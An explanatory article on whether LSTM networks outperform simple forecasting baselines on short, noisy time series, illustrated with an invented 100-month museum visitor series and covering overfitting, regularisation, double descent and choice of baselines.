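# LSTMs and simpler forecasting models on short, noisy and incomplete data

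## The models being compared and how they are scored

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales. Forecasting a series means estimating its future values, usually from its past ones. Statisticians have long done this with short formulas that have a few adjustable numbers. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which come from machine learning, read a sequence step by step and carry a learned internal state forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is an RNN with gates that control what the state keeps, adds and outputs.

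Researchers disagree about whether LSTMs are worth using on short series. Neural networks did poorly in the older forecasting competitions, and Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, suggest one reason is that single series are often too short for complex models. A method built around an RNN then won the 2018 M4 competition, which had 100,000 series. It learned from many series together, so its success is weak evidence that an LSTM would work well on a single series of a hundred values.

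The examples here use one invented series of that size, a museum's monthly visitors in thousands for 100 months starting in January.

### Cutting the series into windows

Each training example, or window, uses 12 consecutive months as inputs and the following month as the value to predict. In a 100-month series, months 1 to 12 predict month 13, months 2 to 13 predict month 14, and so on until months 88 to 99 predict month 100. This gives a table with 100 − 12 = 88 rows, twelve input columns and one target column, which turns forecasting into an ordinary prediction problem.

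Neighbouring rows share eleven of their twelve inputs, so the table mostly repeats the same hundred numbers and holds much less information than 88 unrelated examples would. A longer input window also leaves fewer rows, only 76 with 24 months of input.

*Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (Pagliaro and Anzalone, 2026) describes three ways to forecast a whole year ahead. A recursive forecaster predicts month 101, uses that prediction as an input to predict month 102, and so on, so early errors spread into later months. A direct forecaster trains a separate model for each month ahead. A multi-output model predicts all twelve months at once, and each of its windows needs twelve inputs and twelve targets, which leaves 77 windows.

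### The baselines

A baseline is a simpler forecasting model that the LSTM must beat to be worth using. In the formulas below, $y_t$ is the value in month $t$, a hat marks a forecast, $T$ is the last observed month (100 here) and $s$ is the length of the seasonal cycle (12 here).

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier:

$$\hat y_{T+k} = y_{T+k-s}, \qquad k \le s$$

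The seasonal naive method forecasts each month using the count from the same month a year earlier, so it has no parameters to estimate. For example, if month 89, a May, had a count of 55, the forecast for the following May, month 101, is also 55. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, this is the best possible forecast when each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise.

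Exponential smoothing keeps a running level and nudges it towards each new value:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{T+k} = \ell_T$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, an old level of 44 and a count of 50 in month 100, the new level is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 44 = 45.8. The method is called exponential smoothing because the weights on past counts shrink exponentially, from 0.3 for the latest month to 0.21 for the one before it and 0.147 for the one before that. The simplest form forecasts 45.8 for every future month. Holt's version, which *rfBLT* (2025) states in full, also smooths the slope of the level and extends the forecast along it, and the Holt-Winters version adds a seasonal pattern. Papers often call the whole family ETS, for error, trend and seasonality.

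An autoregression of order $p$, or AR($p$), is a weighted sum of the last $p$ values plus a constant $c$ and a random error $\varepsilon_t$:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose $p = 3$, the last three counts were 40, 46 and 50, and fitting gave $c = 5$ and weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, starting from the most recent month. The forecast for month 101 is 5 + 30 + 9.2 + 4 = 48.2. This is well below the seasonal naive forecast because the model uses only the previous three months and so cannot account for May being a busy month.

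ARIMA extends this in two ways. It can model the month-to-month changes $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ instead of the values, which removes a trend, and it adds a weighted sum of recent forecast errors. With one round of differencing:

$$\Delta y_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\,\Delta y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

Seasonal versions of ARIMA add terms from twelve months back. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that ARIMA copes with trending data simply by differencing it, which anyone can also do before training a neural network. Papers sometimes describe this as a special ability of ARIMA.

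Linear regression on lagged values fits a weighted sum to the window table, and the forecaster chooses the columns:

$$\hat y_t = b_0 + \sum_{j \in L} b_j\, y_{t-j}$$

Here $L$ is the set of chosen lags. With lags 1, 2 and 3, this is the third-order autoregression again. With lags 1 and 12 on monthly data, the model has three numbers to estimate and can use both last month's value and the value from the same month last year. Further columns can hold a holiday flag or a recent average, and a penalty on large weights can make the estimates more stable. Gradient-boosted trees, usually built with XGBoost or LightGBM, are fitted to the same table and add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

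### Inside the LSTM

At each step an LSTM layer receives an input $x_t$ of $m$ numbers and carries two lists of $n$ numbers from the step before: the cell state $C_{t-1}$, which is its long-term store, and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which is its latest output. The number $n$ is the number of units. Hewamalage and colleagues write the update as follows (the order of the lines is changed here):

$$
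\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o)\\
\tilde C_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c)\\
C_t &= f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde C_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. $W$, $V$ and $b$ are the weights that training adjusts.

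The first three lines define the gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of each stored number the LSTM keeps, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate content $\tilde C_t$ is added to the store. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the store passes to the hidden state, which a final layer uses to compute the forecast. For a single unit with a stored value of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4, the new stored value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.46.

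The fifth line is the reason for the LSTM's design. Training sends the forecast error backwards through the steps to work out how each weight should change. In a plain RNN, repeated multiplication tends to shrink this error signal to nothing, so the network learns little from distant inputs. Along the LSTM's cell state, each step multiplies the signal only by the forget gate, so it hardly shrinks when the gate is near 1.

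How close the forget gate is to 1 matters a lot for the museum. If the network reads one month at a time, it has to keep last May's count in the store for about twelve steps. A forget gate of 0.9 leaves 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the count, and a gate of 0.99 leaves 89%. So the LSTM must learn from 88 windows to use the value from a year earlier, which the seasonal naive forecast does by design. Hewamalage and colleagues make this easier in some of their networks by feeding in a block of recent months at each step. One of their rules of thumb makes the block 1.25 times the seasonal cycle, or 15 months here.

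Counting the weights takes one line. Each of the first four equations has a matrix $W$ with $n \times n$ entries, a matrix $V$ with $n \times m$ entries and a list $b$ of $n$ entries, so the layer has

$$4\,\bigl(n(m+n)+n\bigr)$$

weights. For 32 units and one input that is 4 × (32 × 33 + 32) = 4,352. The output layer adds 33 more for a one-month forecast. With the 15-month block as input the layer has 6,144. (The PyTorch library reports 4,480 for the first case because it stores a second, redundant $b$ in each equation. The "peephole" variant of the LSTM also has more weights than the formula gives.) The number of steps does not enter the formula, since the same weights serve every month: reading ten years costs no more of them than reading one.

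The third-order autregression has four parameters, the constant and three $\phi$s. It needs only three months of input, so the museum series gives it 97 windows, or about 24 per parameter. The LSTM has 88 windows and about 49 weights per window. An LSTM with 32 units is not unusually large. *An Objective Performance Evaluation of the LSTM Networks in Time Series Classification* (Sunil and Balasingam, 2026) uses 16 units, which still makes 1,152 weights with one input. The river-flow LSTM in *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) has 260,000 weights, but it was trained on data from 6,375 river basins.

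### Overfitting, and what pooling changes

Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample, so that training error falls while error on new data rises. If a burst pipe shut the museum for most of month 37, a model with enough free weights can learn that the exact run of counts in months 25 to 36 predicts a collapse, which lowers its training error but is useless for later forecasts. Linear regression can overfit too, since a regression with 88 weights can generally reproduce all 88 targets exactly, including the noise and the effect of the burst pipe.

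Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, argue that flexible methods do worse than simpler ones on short series because a small sample may not represent the process that produced it, and a flexible model fits whatever spurious behaviour the sample contains. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, argue that even linear models overfit individual series. They measure overfitting as the gap between the error on new data and the error on training data. A model with a small gap can still be poor. For example, a forecast of 50 every month will have hardly any gap but may still be badly wrong on both the training data and the new data.

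One remedy is to get more training windows by pooling series. A local model is fitted to one series, while a global model has a single set of weights trained on many series. If the museum belongs to a group of 50, each with 100 months of records, then 50 local LSTMs have 217,600 weights in total, and each learns from 88 windows. One global LSTM has 4,352 weights and learns from 4,400 windows.

The terms cause some confusion because a global model need not use one museum's visitor numbers to predict another's. It usually forecasts each series from that series' own past, and only the weights are shared across series. An RNN keeps a separate internal state for each series.

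### sMAPE and MASE

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the forecast errors, here in thousands of visitors. It can't be compared between a large museum and a small one, so papers rescale it, most often in one of two ways.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, sMAPE, divides each miss by the average of the actual and forecast values. Over $H$ forecast months:

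$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{200\,|y_{T+k}-\hat y_{T+k}|}{|y_{T+k}|+|\hat y_{T+k}|}$$

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200 and, despite its name, isn't symmetric. If 50,000 people came, a forecast of 55,000 scores 9.5 and a forecast of 45,000 scores 10.5, so the measure slightly favours models that guess high. It is also unreliable near zero. In a month with no visitors, a forecast of one visitor and a forecast of a million both score 200.

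Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, to escape such problems. They tried the usual measures on three real series, one of them monthly sales of a lubricant with some zero months, and only MASE never came out infinite or undefined. It divides the model's average miss by the average miss of a naive forecast on the training data. With the seasonal naive forecast as the yardstick:

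$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}|y_{T+k}-\hat y_{T+k}|}{\frac{1}{T-s}\sum_{t=s+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-s}|}$$

A lower MASE is better. If the museum's count differs from the same month a year earlier by 4 thousand on average, and an LSTM's forecasts for the next twelve months are off by 3 thousand on average, the LSTM's MASE is 0.75.

MASE values can't be compared between papers that scale the errors differently. Hyndman and Koehler's own version scales by the change from one month to the next, and many papers follow them. If the museum's count typically moves by 6 thousand between neighbouring months, the same forecasts score 0.5 on that version. A MASE below 1 also doesn't show that a model beat the baseline in the test year, because the denominator comes from the training years. If the test year was calm and the seasonal naive forecast missed it by only 2.5 thousand, the baseline's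 own MASE is 0.625, which is better than the LSTM's.

### How small is small

Papers use "small" for very different amounts of data. Cerqueira and colleagues start their comparison with training sets of 18 observations, and they call the monthly series of the older M3 competition "extremely small" at 66 to 144 values. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) sets a threshold of 50 observations, with exponential smoothing used below it and an LSTM at or above it. The museum has about twice as much data as that rule requires for an LSTM.

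In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, Kratzert, Gauch, Klotz and colleagues (2024) use the phrase "small, homogeneous data sets" for the record of a single river basin. Such records can be long. The training data in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) run from October 1999 to September 2008, which is 3,288 days for each basin, about 33 times as many time steps as the museum series. The two are much closer in yearly cycles, with nine for the river data and eight and a third for the museum series.

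## Checking how large a network the data can support

The museum's 32-unit LSTM has about 50 weights per training window, which looks like far too many. It is hard to work out how much an extra weight increases forecast error for an LSTM, but for linear regression it takes only a few lines of algebra.

### What one more parameter costs

Take a regression with $n$ training rows and $p$ parameters, counting the constant. Assume that the regression can represent the true relationship, and that each target equals its true value plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the other errors. In matrix form, $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$. The least-squares fit is

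$$\hat y = Hy = X\beta + H\varepsilon, \qquad H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

The matrix $H$ is a projection. From any list of $n$ numbers it keeps the part that lies along the $p$ directions spanned by the columns of $X$, and it drops the rest. The random errors have no preferred direction, so their expected squared size is $\sigma^2$ along each of the $n$ directions. The fit absorbs the errors along $p$ of them, and only the errors along the other $n-p$ appear as training error:

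$$E_{\text{train}} = \frac{(n-p)\,\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

Now suppose the same $n$ situations come round again with new random errors. The forecast still contains the old ones, $H\varepsilon$. Old and new errors are unrelated, so their squared sizes add:

$$E_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\sigma^2 + p\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right)$$

Each parameter lowers the average squared error on the training rows by $\sigma^2/n$ and raises it on new data by the same amount.

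A third-order autoregression has $p = 4$, and one that uses the last 24 months has $p = 25$. Take $n = 90$, close to the museum's 88 windows, and random errors with a standard deviation of 4 thousand visitors, so $\sigma^2 = 16$. The small model has an expected squared error of 15.3 on the training rows and 16.7 on new data, while the large model has 11.6 on the training rows and 20.4 on new data. In square roots, the large model has the smaller error on the training months (3.4 thousand visitors against 3.9) but the larger error on new ones (4.5 against 4.1). In practice the large model would also have fewer rows to learn from, which would make it worse still.

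The 21 extra lags may still improve the forecasts. Estimating their coefficients adds $21\sigma^2/90$, or about $0.23\sigma^2$, to the expected squared error, so they help if they explain more than that much of the variation that the small model misses. With 900 rows, they would only have to explain a tenth as much.

The formula for new data is too optimistic because it assumes that the old inputs recur (fixed-X error), whereas next year's windows will contain new inputs (random-X error). Patil and Du (2024) argue in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that random-X error suits modern machine learning better. For independent, normally distributed inputs, random-X error is about $\sigma^2(1 + p/(n-p-1))$, which gives 1.05$\sigma^2$ for $p = 4$ and 1.39$\sigma^2$ for $p = 25$. At $p = 80$, it is 9.9$\sigma^2$, compared with 1.9$\sigma^2$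 from the fixed-X formula.

Neither formula works once $p$ exceeds $n$. The first would give a negative training error, which is impossible. At $p = n$ the fit passes through every target. When $p > n$, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training data exactly but give different forecasts for new months. The forecast error then depends on which of these solutions the training procedure reaches.

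For a network, the number of weights can also mislead, because training may leave much of the network's freedom unused. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, use a measure called effective degrees of freedom:

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t}\operatorname{Cov}(y_t, \hat y_t)$$

Effective degrees of freedom (df) add up how strongly the fitted values follow the observed ones. For least squares, df equals $p$, the number of fitted coefficients. For any method, the error on new outcomes at the same inputs (fixed-X error) exceeds the training error by $2\sigma^2\,\text{df}/n$ on average, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ is the number of observations. For example, a regression with an intercept and 1,000 very heavily penalized predictors has about 1 effective degree of freedom, while one with an intercept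 and 15 unpenalized predictors has 16.

### The 2018 comparison on 1,045 monthly series

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, tested an LSTM on series about as short as the museum's. They used 1,045 monthly series of 81 to 126 months from the M3 competition, mostly business and economic data. They held out the last 18 months of each series, leaving 63 to 108 months for training, and forecast those 18 months one step ahead. They compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning ones.

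Their LSTM had three inputs, six units and one output. If the three months enter one at a time, the LSTM layer has 4 × (6 × 7 + 6) = 192 weights and the output layer has 7, for a total of 199. If they enter together as a single step, the total is 247. A series of 63 to 108 months yields 60 to 105 windows, so this network, though much smaller than the 32-unit one, still has roughly two to four weights per window.

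| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Fit error (%) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 7.12 | 0.47 | 2.30 | 36 |
| ARIMA | 7.19 | 0.47 | 2.59 | 47 |
| Naive 2 | 8.58 | 0.56 | 3.66 | 1.3 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 8.39 | 0.55 | 2.11 | 83 |
| Simple RNN | 9.48 | 0.54 | 1.98 | 23 |
| LSTM | 11.67 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 49 |

Naive 2 removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network without recurrence. Fit error is the mean squared error on the training months divided by the square of the series' average. Computing time is expressed as a multiple of the time Naive 2 takes on the untransformed data.

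Of these six, the LSTM fits the past best but forecasts worst, with the highest sMAPE of all ten machine-learning methods. The simple RNN had the same three inputs and six units but about a quarter of the weights. It fitted the past slightly worse and forecast much better. Its sMAPE was worse than Naive 2's, but its MASE of 0.54 was better than that of both Naive 2 and the MLP. The two measures could disagree like this because of a few series with values near zero, where sMAPE is unreliable. The LSTM did worse than Naive 2 on both measures.

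A crude calculation suggests that textbook overfitting explains only part of the LSTM's deficit. If we treat ARIMA as a four-parameter regression on 90 rows, the LSTM's 29% lower fit error corresponds to about 29 effective parameters by the first formula. With that many parameters, its typical error on new data should be 12% larger than ARIMA's, or 19% larger by the random-X formula. The actual gap was 53% in MASE and 62% in sMAPE. The rest probably comes from how the researchers set up the network.

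They used the same LSTM architecture for all 1,045 series because choosing one for each would have taken too long, but they chose the MLP's number of inputs separately for each series by ten-fold validation. This probably hurt the LSTM, as did limiting it to three inputs, since a network given only three months of data has little use for long-term memory. They picked the LSTM architecture by testing on a random sample of the series. If they scored those tests on the held-out months, that choice helped the LSTM a little.

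Training for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) probably also put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Makridakis and colleagues report no rule for stopping sooner, and in discussing the MLP they acknowledge that it may overfit some series after a few iterations and others after many hundreds. ARIMA had protection against overfitting that the networks lacked, because its software picks the model order with the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each parameter.

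The preprocessing is harder to judge. The researchers tried ten combinations on the MLP, compared its errors on the held-out months, and applied the best combination to every machine-learning method. Choosing on the test months slightly favors the MLP and perhaps the other networks, but the combination that works best for the MLP may not work best for an LSTM. The chosen one stabilizes the variance, removes seasonality and subtracts a linear trend. For the MLP, subtracting the trend improved MASE from 0.56 to 0.55 but worsened sMAPE from 7.96 to 8.39, so the LSTM's sMAPE may also have suffered. Removing seasonality, however, meant that the LSTM didn't have to learn the seasonal pattern from a few cycles.

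The computing times are weak evidence. The LSTM took about as long as automatic ARIMA and about 29 times as long as simple exponential smoothing, which scored 7.25 on sMAPE. The researchers ran the recurrent networks in Python and the other networks in R, so the ratios partly reflect software. They also left the LSTM out of their forecasts for the full 18 months ahead. In those forecasts, the slowest MLP version took 4,007 times as long as Naive 2, while the Theta method, one of the most accurate, took 1.7 times as long as Naive 2.

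On balance, these choices probably made the LSTM look worse than it had to, and researchers have continued to dispute the result. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares argued that the ranking depends on sample size, and a 2023 successor study repeated the comparison with newer networks. But a tuned LSTM can still be less accurate than a simpler model. *Modeling financial time series with φ⁴ quantum field theory* (2025) used an automated search to choose the LSTM's size, dropout rate, learning rate and weight decay, and the tuned network still had a larger mean absolute error than regression. Those were financial series, which may contain little that any model could predict.

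### Ways to limit overfitting

Forecasting networks rely mainly on early stopping, dropout and weight decay, according to the survey in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026). These methods can reduce a network's effective degrees of freedom without removing any weights. Each adds at least one setting that the forecaster must choose using the same few months of data.

Early stopping means checking the error on a validation set after every epoch and keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest error. Networks usually start with small weights and behave simply at first, so stopping early limits how closely they can fit the noise. It also leaves less data for training. If the museum's last 12 windows become the validation set, the LSTM trains on 76 and misses the most recent months, which probably resemble next year most. One odd month among the twelve can also shift the stopping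 point. A forecaster can retrain on all 88 windows for the number of epochs that worked best, but then has no validation data left to check the second run.

Using fewer units is the bluntest method. With one month per step and the output layer included, the museum's LSTM would have these weights:

| Units | Weights | Weights per window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 101 | 1.1 |
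| 6 | 199 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1,169 | 13 |
| 32 | 4,385 | 50 |

The network has fewer weights than there are windows only if it has three units or fewer. It then has at most three numbers to store the level, the trend and the time of year.

A strict limit on weights can lead to choosing the wrong network when there is more data. Oviedo (2025), in *Short-Term Regional Electricity Demand Forecasting in Argentina Using LSTM Networks*, trained ten LSTMs on 49,056 hourly samples and used the number of samples per weight to judge the risk of overfitting. The smallest network had the safest ratio, 3.4 samples per weight, but the highest test error. The best network had 300,097 weights, about six per sample, and 20% dropout. It forecast better than the smallest even though its squared error on the test data was 5.5 times its training error, compared with 3.9 times for the smallest. But Oviedo trained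 each network only once, and the largest, with 468,097 weights, did worse than several smaller ones. The training data also cover about 2,000 daily cycles, while the museum's data cover eight full yearly cycles.

The evidence that small networks do better is sometimes weak. In *KAN vs LSTM Performance in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), an LSTM with two layers of 10 units had the lowest test error of the sizes listed. The six-layer networks also performed poorly on the training data, which suggests trouble in training rather than overfitting. But in separate runs with varying starting weights and data splits, a 100-unit network had an average error of 0.046, compared with 0.065 for a 10-unit network that used a different activation function. The 100-unit network's error had a spread of 0.022, about half its average.

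Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps offsetting the shrinkage. Decay uses no data, but it can make an LSTM forget too quickly. If it pulls both the weights and the constant $b_f$ of a forget gate to zero, the gate sits at $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and after twelve months the store keeps 0.5¹², or 0.02%, of last May's count. This is a good reason not to apply decay to the constants. *Deep-π* (2026), which estimates trend inflation with networks that have many parameters relative to the months of data, applies decay to the weight matrices but not to the constants or the autoregressive coefficients. For the museum, the forecaster could also train the LSTM to predict the difference from the seasonal naive forecast. Shrinking the output weights then pulls the forecast towards that baseline instead of a flat line.

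The strength of weight decay is easy to misjudge because it can depend on the learning rate. The tuned LSTM in *Modeling financial time series with φ⁴ quantum field theory* had a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01. Its optimiser multiplies the two, so the decay shrinks the weights by one part in a million per update. Over ten thousand updates that removes about 1%, which is hardly any regularisation.

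Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Input dropout zeroes some of the incoming values, and recurrent dropout zeroes some of the values in the hidden state that passes from one step to the next. The 25-unit LSTM in *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) used both, along with weight decay and early stopping. Without input dropout, its validation error climbed while its training error fell quickly. In *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025), LSTMs with dropout also beat those without. The smallest network in that paper, a 60-unit layer that reads the window in both directions, has 29,760 weights for a single input series.

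Dropout can also erase information the network needs to retain. If it were applied to the cell state at a rate of 20% per month, with a new random draw each time, a stored value would have a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of lasting a year. Applying dropout only to the hidden state avoids this, as does using the same draw for the whole window. The effect also varies by series. In *Synaptic Pruning* (2025), dropout cut an LSTM's error on air-quality data from 0.863 to 0.803, raised it on the S&P 500 from 0.463 to 0.506, and barely changed it on household electricity use. The error on Bitcoin prices fell from 0.480 to 0.467, but that gain is far smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval around 0.480 runs from 0.34 to 0.62.

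The best dropout rate seems to depend on the noise, though the evidence comes from Transformers, a newer type of network that processes all time steps at once. *DropoutTS* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to synthetic series. For one Transformer, a fixed dropout rate hindered learning at low noise and was too weak at medium noise. At high noise, the noise itself acted as a regulariser. So a forecaster can't safely copy a rate from a paper about a much cleaner or noisier series.

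Noise injection makes deliberate use of that last effect. Adding random numbers $\eta$ with variance $s^2$ to a linear model's inputs changes its expected squared error to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - w^\top(x+\eta))^2\right] = (y - w^\top x)^2 + s^2\|w\|^2$$

which is the old error plus a penalty on large weights. For an LSTM the match is only approximate. Zheng, Zhou and Chen (2021), in *RLSTM*, took a different route and trained a layer of pure random numbers beside a 32-unit LSTM, then combined the two outputs. On the Shanghai index their model beat a plain LSTM most clearly when it trained on only 30% of the data, and with more data the difference mostly disappeared. That 30% is still about 1,400 days. They compared it only with other LSTM models, so their results don't show whether it would beat repeating yesterday's value. And on a short, noisy series, too much extra noise drowns whatever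 pattern is there.

Averaging over seeds means training the same network from several random starting points and averaging the forecasts. It doesn't reduce the data available for training. Suppose a single LSTM's squared error for the museum is 22, made up of 16 from randomness in the visits, 3 from mistakes that every run makes, and 3 from the random starting weights. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the last part to about 0.3 and the total to 19.3, but leaves the other two parts unchanged. If all ten networks learned that the run of counts before the burst pipe predicts a collapse, the averaged forecast will repeat that mistake.

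The gains from averaging vary. Makridakis and colleagues averaged 100 MLPs for each series and called the improvement negligible. For the LSTM they averaged the errors of ten runs, not the forecasts, so the score depends less on the luck of a single run but the LSTM gets no benefit from averaging. Seeds matter more for echo state networks, which are RNNs with random, fixed internal weights and a trained output layer. They have far fewer weights to learn, which makes them an obvious candidate for short series. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), they were fairly stable on average across many monthly and quarterly series, but an unlucky draw could produce large errors on a single one. The macroeconomic forecasts in *From Many Models, One* (2025) combine many such networks for this reason. Forecasters should not train many networks and report only the best. Sitaula and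 Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, name this among three habits that inflate published results on stock indices. They train each of their own configurations 30 times and report averages.

### More weights than data

A serious objection to this counting is a pattern called double descent. In many experiments, the error on new data rises as a model grows, peaks when the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. This also happens in models other than neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to about three decades before it recently became well known, and plots it for both a linear model and an image classifier.

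Linear regression shows why it can happen. Beyond $p = n$ many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and suppose the procedure picks the one with the smallest weights. With more columns, it can spread the noise over more of them, and each does less harm. Guo and colleagues give the formula for the case where the inputs predict nothing. With $\gamma = p/n$ above 1, the error on new data is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\right)$$

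This is 11$\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 1.1$, 2$\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 2$ and 1.02$\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 50$. When nothing is predictable, the best possible forecast is the plain average, and a regression with the same ratio of parameters to rows as the museum's 32-unit LSTM would do about as well because its forecasts come close to that average. If there is a real pattern, the smallest weights that fit the data lose most of it too. With unrelated inputs, they keep on average only a fraction $n/p$ of the true weights, or 2% at $\gamma = 50$.

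Guo and colleagues tested this on US stock returns with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months, a range that includes the length of the museum's record. They turned 15 predictors into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random mixtures of the predictors, and fitted a linear model to them. Double descent appeared at all three window lengths. But at every size, a model penalised so heavily that it nearly reproduced the historical average had a lower error. With 12-month windows, the unpenalised model with 12,000 features also did slightly worse than the historical average. When they chose the penalty by validation, they ended up with the largest one available in 48% of months, and the typical model had about 2.5 effective degrees of freedom. Stock returns are close to unpredictable, which makes this a hard test for any flexible model, and the results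 might differ for a series with a strong pattern.

Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye (2026) make the best case for large models on little data in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*. They simulated a series with a nonlinear rule and refitted a random-feature model to the latest 20 values at every step, using the last seven values as inputs. The average test residual was 1.00 with 2 features, 3.17 with 16 and 820 with 20, where the number of features equals the number of observations. It then fell to 0.78 with 64 features and 0.54 with 16,384, well below its lowest point before the peak.

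On real data, their model had 8,192 features and a 21-step window. It beat a linear filter on minute-by-minute exchange rates, scoring 1.36 against 2.33 (lower is better). On electricity demand, which has a strong daily pattern and less noise, the linear filter did better, scoring 0.95 against 1.01, and ran about 500 times faster. The filter had a longer window of 272 steps, so the two differed in more than model size. Their tables omit the natural baseline for an exchange rate, a forecast that repeats the last value.

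These models are linear in their weights, and the evidence for double descent in real networks is weaker. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) confirms it for linear regression, random features and random forests but suggests that for some neural networks it is an artefact of how researchers measure size and set the starting weights. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports part of the effect at every training-set size on MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images, and notes that very wide networks helped even with few examples. But each of those images has 784 pixels, far more than the 12 numbers in a museum window.

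Test error can also fall, rise and fall again as training goes on. In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023) trained three Transformers for up to 1,000 epochs, where earlier papers had used about 10, and argued against stopping at the first sign of overfitting. With longer training, one of the three, FEDformer, improved on about 62% of the benchmarks. But the test error of another, Autoformer, more than doubled on exchange rates at the 336-step horizon, from 0.51 to 1.08.

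None of these experiments trains an LSTM on a single short series, so it is unclear whether the museum would see a second descent. Waiting for one also conflicts with early stopping, the most common remedy for overfitting. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is no longer expected when training stops early. A forecaster who keeps training in the hope of a second descent needs validation data to tell whether it has arrived, and the museum has only 12 months of it in the split above.

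## Choosing baselines and a test that a short series allows

Whether the museum's LSTM is worth using depends on how it compares with simpler models on months not used to build any of them. The museum can set aside only a few months for that test, so chance affects the result more than it would with a long series, and a careless setup can make the LSTM appear better than the simpler models when it isn't.

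### Which baselines to run

The forecaster should start with the cheapest model, because an LSTM that clearly loses to it needs no further testing.

| Order | Baseline | Explanation that an LSTM win rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naive forecast (repeat the last value) | The LSTM only follows the series one step behind |
| 2 | Seasonal naive forecast | It has learned only the calendar |
| 3 | Exponential smoothing with trend and season | It gains only by averaging out noise |
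| 4 | Seasonal ARIMA with an automatically chosen order | It gains only from linear links between months |
| 5 | Penalised linear regression on the LSTM's own inputs | It gains only from better inputs or preprocessing |
| 6 | Boosted trees or a small MLP on the same inputs | It gains only from being nonlinear, and needs no recurrent state |

The naive forecast matters most for series that wander. Hewamalage and colleagues point out in their guide to forecast evaluation that it is the best possible forecast for a random walk, where each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, so any other method can beat it only by chance. Stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks. For the museum, the regression is probably the most informative baseline, because the LSTM differs from it only in being nonlinear and carrying a state.

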